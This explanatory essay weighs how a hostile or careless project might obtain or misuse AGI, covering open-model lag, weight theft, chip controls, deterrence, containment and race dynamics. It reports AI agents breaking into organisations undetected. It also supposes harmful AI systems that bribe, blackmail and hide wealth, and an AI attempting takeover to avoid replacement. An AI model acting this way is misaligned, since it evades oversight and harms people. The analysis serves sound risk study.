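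This test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also gives two reasons to think its figure is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include a model that few people have tested.

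In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which looked only at hacking. It reported that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated corporate networks. One of these requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

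AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its results don't show how far open models lag in biology or persuasion, or whether they will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

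Later figures range from about two months to seven. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on a separate index of hacking ability in October 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index and found that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before. The lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open model, so a single reading depends heavily on its date.

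General benchmark scores can also make an open model look closer to the leading models in dangerous skills than it is. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. But when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking, they found it significantly below the most recent leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so Amodei's estimate and the benchmark results could both have been right.

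Even a very small group can use open models. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched leading performance within a year or less. Bigger open models are cheap to rent. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with a leading Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

A cult can therefore have roughly last year's best AI, but that is not AGI. To build AGI, it would have to do the research that the leading companies haven't finished. Its best chance is that someone else finishes the work and publishes the result. It is hard to predict whether anyone will, because companies change their policies. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, and Meta then moved towards closed ones, but Amazon released the weights of a large model called Ergo in December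 2026.

### What a four-month lag means

A lag figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if everyone keeps the same pace.

Suppose the leader is 12 months from AGI at today's pace, and a minority project is four months behind. AI systems then start to do much of the leader's research and double its pace. The minority project might continue at its old pace, or it might still copy each of the leader's advances within four months.

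| | Steady progress | Leader speeds up, follower does not | Leader speeds up, follower copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader builds AGI | Month 12 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Follower builds AGI | Month 16 | Month 16 | Month 10 |
| Follower's delay | 4 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Leader's progress beyond AGI by then, in months at today's pace | 4 | 20 | 8 |

If progress is steady, the world has four months to prepare for a second AGI controlled by a much worse group. That is very little time to repair insecure software around the world, let alone pass laws.

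When the leader pulls away, the minority project still builds its AGI in month 16. Its reach probability falls only if the leader's 20 months of extra progress make that AGI less dangerous, for example by finding and fixing the weaknesses it would exploit. A leader that used those months for selling products or getting further ahead of its rivals would do little to reduce the danger. If the minority project can keep copying the leader, the leader's acceleration brings the minority project's AGI forward by six months.

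If a leader were pulling away, the backward-looking lag would increase only slowly. In the middle column, when the leader builds AGI in month 6, the follower is at a level the leader passed five months earlier, but it needs another ten months to reach AGI.

AI already does some of the research at leading AGI projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. People remain central to the work. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A poorer project could not easily match that spending, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices.

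So far the lag in public models shows no clear sign of widening. This is only weak evidence that the follower can keep up, because the leaders' unreleased models may be well ahead of any in the indexes.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can copy another company's stronger model without its weights by collecting a large number of the model's answers and training its own model on them, a process usually called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this is the most useful shortcut for developers short of computing power, and guesses, with low confidence, that it lets them match the stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computing power.

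Training on another model's answers transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A model with 7 billion parameters that trained on R1's answers scored 92.8% in mathematics but only 49.1% in science. A project can therefore copy a narrow skill much more cheaply than the general intelligence that defines AGI.

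Companies and officials say this copying is already common. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. According to Fast Company Middle East, someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it worked. The accusers have commercial or political reasons to attribute their rivals' success to copying, but the technique is well established.

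A project that copies a leading model by distillation still needs access to that model. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly keep their most powerful models to themselves. If the first AGI also stays inside the company that builds it, other projects can't distill it.

### Stealing the weights

Theft would get around that obstacle. A model's weights are computer files, and a project that stole them would avoid the whole cost of training. It could also get a system that the developer had never released, in which case it would not lag behind the developer on the day of the theft.

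In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A company guards an unreleased flagship much more closely than a research model that it sends to outsiders, so this leak is weak evidence of how often a determined thief would succeed. Public evidence is scarce in any case, since companies have little reason to disclose a theft and may not notice one. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

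A thief also needs enough chips to run the model at a useful scale and enough skilled people to keep improving it, or the copy soon falls behind. A state is the best-placed minority project because it may already have an intelligence service, data centres and engineers. A criminal gang could do damage with a few copies, but it would struggle to run the hundreds of thousands that make AGI so powerful.

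### Taking over a leading project

It may be easier for a leading project to adopt bad aims than for a project with bad aims to catch up, because the leading project already has the chips, staff and models. This could happen if a new owner had different aims, a founder changed his mind, or a government took control in a crisis.

The formal purposes of AGI projects change. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2020. Five years later, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated social purpose but can also make money for investors. The nonprofit kept formal control, and the change doesn't prove that OpenAI's aims are bad, but it shows how much a leading project's structure can change in the time it may take to build AGI.

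Staff are an important obstacle to such a project. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. Employees who can reverse a board's decision could presumably also resist an owner who wanted to use AGI to seize power. But the same episode showed that a board with a legal duty to put humanity first could not enforce its decision. Employees will also have less power to resist as AI does more of their work.

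The chance of such a takeover is very hard to estimate, since there are few leading projects and no clear case of one turning hostile. A project seems very unlikely to suddenly adopt the goal of exterminating humanity. It is much easier to imagine one gradually coming to serve one government or one person, with each step looking reasonable to most of the people involved.

### Falling and rising costs

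Staying at the frontier gets more expensive every year. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In the study that Human Progress quotes, the hardware cost of the leading supercomputers doubled every year.

Meanwhile, the training compute needed to reach any given level of ability is falling. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, scored higher with about a sixth of the training compute, a nearly threefold reduction each year. One pair of models is limited evidence, but the downward trend is clear enough.

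If the first AGI costs $10 billion to train, and the cost of training an equally capable one then falls by two-thirds each year, training one would cost about $41 million after five years. Many companies and some cults could afford that. A minority project that could never afford to be first might therefore be able to build AGI a few years later. By then, others might have much more capable systems, which they could use to stop the project if they wanted to.

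### Secret projects

Nobody can estimate these chances properly without knowing who is trying to build AGI. The 2020 survey may have missed about six projects. These would hardly matter if they were hobby groups, but one hidden state programme could matter more than all the projects the survey listed.

A site the size of New Carlisle is almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI tracks such sites with satellite images and public permits, and a foreign intelligence service can presumably do better. But a developer could train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 with 2,000 H100s in about 12 weeks. The chips would draw two or three megawatts, and an ordinary data centre could house them without attracting attention.

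Satellites also don't show what happens inside a building. Epoch AI lists Musk's company as the owner of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, and Anthropic as its user, so even knowing who owns a data centre may not tell an observer whose models run there. A government that wanted to build AGI secretly would do better to hide the programme inside a company's known data centre than to hide a data centre.

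### A handful of actors or many

All this could mean that only a few actors matter. Perhaps a dozen companies and two governments can train a leading model, and Epoch AI's evidence suggests that cleverness doesn't fully make up for having a tenth of the computing power. Open models trail in the abilities that matter most for harm, and leading developers may keep their best systems private. Because the largest projects in 2020 had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that policymakers might do well to focus on the largest.

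But about half of the projects on the same list published their code, which Fitzgerald and colleagues considered a policy problem because it let anyone work on AGI. People who expect access to spread now have much stronger evidence. Strong open models arrive within months of closed ones, copying a model costs little, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The view that only a few actors can build AGI is very probably right about the first AGI, which a small hostile group has almost no chance of building. Three or five years later, nearly anyone with money could have AGI, unless the leading projects stop publishing weights and protect the ones they keep. A hostile group's chance of getting AGI therefore depends mostly on what more capable projects do first.

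The few-actors view gives limited reassurance about partisan and indifferent projects, because one of the few actors could be a state that wants to dominate its rivals or a founder who answers to nobody.

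## Whether others could stop the project or its system

A government or a rival could shut down a minority project capable of building AGI before it does so, though this depends above all on finding the project. If nobody shuts it down, people might still contain its system, which means stopping it before it causes a catastrophe. Containment depends on how well defence can keep up with attack.

### Controlling the chips

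Chips are the easiest part of an AGI project to control, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

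In November 2026 the American government issued a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China, or from certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. If a data centre withholds information about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

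A company with 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could still train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it does not restrict a cult or a ruthless company based in Texas. It also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

Smuggling is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Most of that estimate is extrapolation, but indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. If a project needed 2,000 chips for one large training run, that would be 0.3% of the median estimate.

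American lawmakers have proposed making chips easier to trace. Under the Chip Security Act, officials could rely on inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The signals can limit where a chip might be because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of it, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but officials would then have a reason to investigate because it had stopped answering.

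The semiconductor industry's American trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", while a congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. A more basic problem is that the bill calls for periodic inspections rather than random ones, so a smuggler with enough notice could move the evidence, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this point doesn't require much. Congress was still considering the bill in early December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

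Even perfect tracking would show only where a chip is, so a project that bought its chips legally and kept them at the declared location could still train any system it wanted.

### Reporting, licences and who the law covers

Governments could instead ask developers what they are training. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several newer laws use similar thresholds to determine which developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents or assess the risks of their models.

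| Law | Training compute | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Some duties at any size; a published safety framework only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| European Union's AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No minimum |

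Illinois's SB 315 also uses thresholds for size and compute.

These thresholds are high. Epoch AI's estimates put Kimi K2.5 below both thresholds and GPT-5 below the American one, although California also counts computing used for later fine-tuning. European officials can designate a model below their threshold as a systemic risk if its abilities justify it, but they have to know that it exists.

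A cult that adapts an open-weight model would almost certainly fall outside all three laws in the table, as would most criminal gangs. A new laboratory with no product and billions of dollars from a wealthy founder could pass the compute threshold and still fall outside New York's law and the stricter part of California's. The EU's law doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and American states can't regulate the Chinese or Russian army. These laws therefore mainly cover large commercial developers, including indifferent ones, and miss most of the partisan and hostile projects.

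A licensing system would go further than rules that mostly require disclosure, because a developer would need permission before a large training run, as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. A regulator could then refuse a project with bad aims or poor controls. But an applicant can lie about its aims, and a hidden project would not apply. Licensing would work against hidden projects only if chip sellers and data centres had to refuse customers without a licence and someone checked that they did.

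A treaty could extend these checks across borders. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an unusually strict version in which nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s would take nearly 60 years to train Kimi K2.5, so this limit would stop even a well-funded cult from secretly training a large model, unless it combined chips hidden in many places. It would also put many universities and ordinary companies under inspection. Other proposals would allow larger unmonitored clusters, which would be cheaper to enforce but easier to exploit as algorithms improved. All these proposals need inspectors who can enter data centres and governments willing to act on the inspectors' findings, including against themselves.

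### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States may act against a rival's AGI project without waiting for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state seemed close to an AGI that would let it dominate the others, a rival could corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each state might decide not to try to build such an AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They compare MAIM to Cold War nuclear deterrence and say that it may soon exist whether or not anyone plans it.

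MAIM would work best against a state that builds enormous data centres and has a lot to lose. Even then, a rival state would need to know what is happening inside them. Satellites can photograph a cooling plant, but a decisive improvement in an algorithm might leave no visible sign, so the rival would need spies or access to the project's computers. It might start a war over an ordinary AI system if it overestimated the project's progress, or act too late if it underestimated it.

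*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but lists several limits. Threats could lead to military escalation. Deterrence would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. And if projects learned to protect themselves against cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten one another only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

A doomsday cult is hard to deter because it may not care about punishment, and nobody can threaten a group they haven't found. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore relies instead on keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists.

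### What the United States and China have agreed

Most of these measures would need support from the United States and China, which have only recently begun to talk seriously. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but little followed until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026.

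In May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying one purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. One expert quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which incidents deserved a warning.

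Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

None of these agreements limits training or lets inspectors from one country visit data centres in the other, so they offer almost no protection against a minority project run by either government. The prospects of stopping a cult or criminal gang are better, because neither government wants such a group to have AGI and each can police its own territory. A warning channel could also help the two governments contain a system that had already escaped.

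### Many good systems against a few bad ones

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, has argued that a harmful AGI would be contained. If a malicious person built one, he said, large, well-funded groups of decent people could build systems, a kind of AGI police, to take it down. His argument relies on most people not wanting a catastrophe, which should put most of the computing power, money and talent on their side.

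In 2019, alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out a more careful version, called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

Suppose a harmful AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99% with the help of AIs that serve them. If the harmful AI finds a way to gain influence, people can divide their share into 99 equal parts and use each one in the same way. Since all 100 parts are using the same strategy, none should do better than the others on average, and people should keep about 99% of the influence. People don't need to predict the harmful AI's plan for this to work, as long as their own AIs are equally good at making plans.

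Christiano lists many exceptions. AIs that serve people might be less capable than harmful ones, for instance because alignment is difficult or expensive. A harmful AI might manipulate people into wanting the wrong things. People also care about many things besides long-term influence, and may spend resources on present comforts while a harmful AI invests its own. An AI that defers to its users may have to accept their mistakes. The argument also depends on the two sides competing for something. If one side only wants to destroy what the other has, copying its strategy doesn't help the other side.

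The opposing view is that an attacker can succeed even when it is far behind the defenders. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful good AGIs could fail to stop bad ones because destruction is often easier than protection, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack the resources they need. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or social resilience would solve the problem. Yudkowsky has made a related argument that a careful project achieves little by building a safe AGI that is too weak to stop anyone else, because a less careful rival may build a dangerous one months later.

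Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis applies the same worry to technology in general. The hypothesis is that at some level of technological development, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if nearly everyone in that world had good intentions, a few people would eventually use such bombs to destroy cities. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis.

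Whether others could stop a harmful AI depends on what it tries to do. LeCun's numbers and Christiano's symmetry matter a great deal if it has to outcompete everybody else, but much less if it has to succeed only once.

### Engineered disease

An engineered disease is the strongest case for Byrnes and Bostrom. The attacker needs only an AI good enough to help make and spread a dangerous pathogen, not the best one. An AGI built a year after the first might do this just as well, unless the leading projects had spent that year preparing. Defenders also can't copy the strategy, since releasing a second disease wouldn't protect anyone from the first.

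Defences against disease take a long time to deploy. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines in December. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days. If a disease had infected 1,000 people when doctors noticed it, and cases doubled every five days, about a billion people would have caught it 100 days later without other measures. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate billions.

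Defenders have the best chance if they act before an attack. Protective masks, cleaner indoor air and checks on DNA orders work against many diseases, including unknown ones. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the software used to screen DNA orders often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They found this weakness before any known attacker used it. But the remaining 3% might be enough for a determined group, and a state that makes its own DNA can avoid the screening entirely.

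A shortage of laboratories and skilled people also limits the attacker, because someone has to grow the pathogen and practical mistakes could ruin a plan that works in theory. This limit protects much better against a lone fanatic than against a government, and automated laboratories could weaken it.

### Cyberattack

Greater numbers and a technological lead help defenders more in cybersecurity. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner repair it, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in 2026 partly so that companies responsible for important software could use it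 to find flaws before hackers did.

A lead of four to seven months, which is about how far AISI found open models behind closed ones in hacking, could therefore be valuable, depending on how quickly people install repairs. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need to keep an old scanner running for years, and the scanner's manufacturer may no longer exist. A minority project that finally gets a powerful hacking AI will target hospitals with such equipment rather than updated browsers.

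An attacker needs only one way into a network, but it must also avoid detection. If each step of the 32-step attack in AISI's simulated network had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, the attacker would have an 81% chance of being detected before it finished. Good monitoring would therefore defeat most attempts against any one organisation. But an attacker with thousands of copies of a system could try 100 organisations, and would expect to complete the attack undetected at about 19 of them.

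The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models support both sides. Hugging Face discovered its intruders, though only after they had got in, while two of the organisations that Anthropic's models breached did not discover theirs. In both cases the developers had plenty of evidence because the agents ran on systems they could inspect, but a minority project would not hand over its records to outsiders.

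*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports Bessent's claim that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the United States can best protect itself by keeping its own laboratories ahead. American models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so he is wrong about where the danger comes from. He may still be right that leading models help defenders, but only if defenders can use them and the models remain under control.

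The law might also hold defenders back. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a company's defensive AI would have to obey the law, because its operators would be liable for what it did. Breaking into a criminal's computer to shut down a harmful AI is usually illegal, even when it would work. Governments could authorize police or intelligence agencies to do this, but private companies own most of the best systems. Changing the law would take time, and a defensive AI allowed to break into any computer it considers dangerous would be dangerous itself.

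### Gradual gain of power

If a harmful system tries to gain power slowly, by making money, winning contracts and finding political allies, it has to compete with everyone else for a long time. The strategy-stealing assumption fits this case best.

Suppose a minority project's AGI starts with 1% of the world's wealth and everyone else has 99%. If both fortunes grow at 10% a year, the shares never change. If the AGI's wealth grows at 30% a year while everyone else's grows at 10%, it needs about 27 years to catch up. If its wealth doubles every year, it needs just under eight. The AGI would therefore need a large advantage in growth, and others would usually have years to notice, copy its methods or seize its property. Most minority projects would start with far less than 1%.

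A harmful system might gain that advantage by doing things that others won't. It could bribe officials and blackmail critics, and it wouldn't need to spend anything on its own comfort. It could also hide how much it owned by dividing its wealth among many companies. Defenders might struggle to agree on when its ambition had become a threat, particularly if it was making its investors rich.

To avoid being stopped, the minority project needs to be ahead or have some advantage that nobody can copy. A project far behind the leaders would have trouble growing faster than they do. The danger comes mainly from partisan projects that already have power. A government, for example, already has an army, police and a tax system, so no other group within its borders could copy its strategy.

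Some harmful systems may also act too soon. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI which expects its developer to replace it might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, since waiting would mean certain defeat. Others might overestimate their abilities. People could defeat either kind of system and learn from the experience, which is a reason to expect some warning before the worst case. A patient system with reliable human protectors would give less warning.

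Each side is right about some cases. Containment is quite likely to work against slow competition by a project that is behind, and it can often work against cyberattacks if people install defences while the leading projects are still ahead. It is weakest against a disease that spreads faster than people can respond. Success in the other cases is less reassuring than it seems, because a hostile project would choose the method with the worst defences.

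### The price of stronger prevention

If containment might fail even once, governments have a reason to prevent dangerous projects from starting. Bostrom lists four ways governments could stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change the mix of motives in the population, or establish extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance (summarised in The Next Web, 2019). He argues that general protection would require both stronger policing, to stop individuals and small groups, and stronger global governance, to stop states from defecting.

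Bostrom's most extreme example is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He presents this as a thought experiment about what complete prevention might involve, and discusses its dangers at length.

Such a system would also watch many innocent people for every guilty one. If 1,000 of the world's eight billion people were planning a catastrophe, and the system wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people. Officers would have to investigate all of them quickly and resist the temptation to flag political opponents too.

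The bigger drawback is the power a world authority would give to whoever ran it. An authority able to stop every secret AGI project could also stop every opposition party, and if a partisan group took it over, nobody would be left to resist that group or stop its own AGI project. Sharing control among several governments would reduce this danger, but it would also slow urgent decisions and give each government a chance to protect its own secret projects.

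Critics doubt that Bostrom's diagnosis justifies so much power. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction so easy, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true and makes a hostile project less likely, but it is less reassuring about AGI than about most weapons, because an indifferent project can cause a catastrophe even if nobody involved wants one.

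Byrnes thinks that preventing out-of-control AGIs may require forcibly stopping all AGI projects, letting friendly AGIs act without human control, or building a huge defence system. Each would require people to trust someone or something with extraordinary power. Monitoring large collections of chips is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone, and it would catch many of the projects most able to build AGI first. But as the cost of training falls, a dangerous project will need fewer chips, so governments that rely on this monitoring will have to watch smaller and smaller collections to get the same protection.

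## How careless projects change the conduct of careful ones

A minority project can raise the risk of catastrophe without building AGI. A careful developer that fears losing to it may skip tests, release a model early or drop a promise to pause, and may then build a harmful system itself.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

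| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, from 0 to µ |
| s | The safety it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much teams mind a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |
| µ | The highest possible capability; if it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners |
| Δ | The gap in capability between the best team and the second best |

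A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A were alone, it would choose total safety and there would be no risk. With B in the race, total safety would give A a score of −0.1, which B could beat with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to B, while A's success would be worth only 0.5 to B, so B would try to win.

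A can prevent this by cutting its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3. To win now, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.3 to B, because A has a 60% chance of succeeding, and B values that success at 0.5. B therefore gives up, but its presence has led A to build an AI that raises the risk of disaster from zero to 40%.

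The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead and e is the level of enmity, or total safety if Δ is at least e. If B's capability were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the risk would be 80%. If it were 0.4 or less, the risk would be zero. Greater enmity also raises the risk, which would be 70% with the original capabilities and an enmity of 1.

Both teams want to avoid a disaster, so neither represents a minority project well. Suppose instead that B is reckless and takes no precautions, regardless of what A does. B's score is then 0.6, and A has to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to beat it, which raises the risk from 40% to about 70%. A is still right to race, because a win for B would mean certain disaster. But if A has mistaken an ordinary rival for a reckless one, it has accepted a 70% risk when it could have won with a 40% risk.

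### More teams and more knowledge

Real teams may not know their rivals' capabilities, or even their own, because nobody knows how hard AGI is to build. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared three levels of knowledge. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and µ.

The easiest case to work out is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ. But it makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and no team then wants to change its safety level.

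Their formulas give these average risks of disaster when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Safety of the winner (at most 1) | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | c/(en − e + 1) | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make things worse, because they make a close race more likely. Greater enmity also makes things worse. If enmity (e) were 1, the three figures for two teams in the µ = 1 column would be 50%, 67% and 67%.

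Adding a team can also lower the risk, as it does when µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Leading companies probably know too much about their rivals for this to apply in practice, since they publish benchmark scores and watch one another closely.

In the table, teams without information about capability are never more dangerous than teams with it, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally increases the danger. But when µ is 1, teams that know only their own capability are more dangerous than teams that know everyone's, because a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

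Nobody can measure µ or e, so these percentages illustrate how the race works rather than estimate the danger from AGI. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, and any added safety slows it down. Actual developers can change course, and some safety work helps them sell their products.

More recent models allow for some of this. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which fits the earlier result about extra teams. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing forever makes no sense even for a selfish firm, because the disaster would harm it too.

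### Weakened pledges to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, as Anthropic had hoped.

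Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause dangerous AI development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, he also said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

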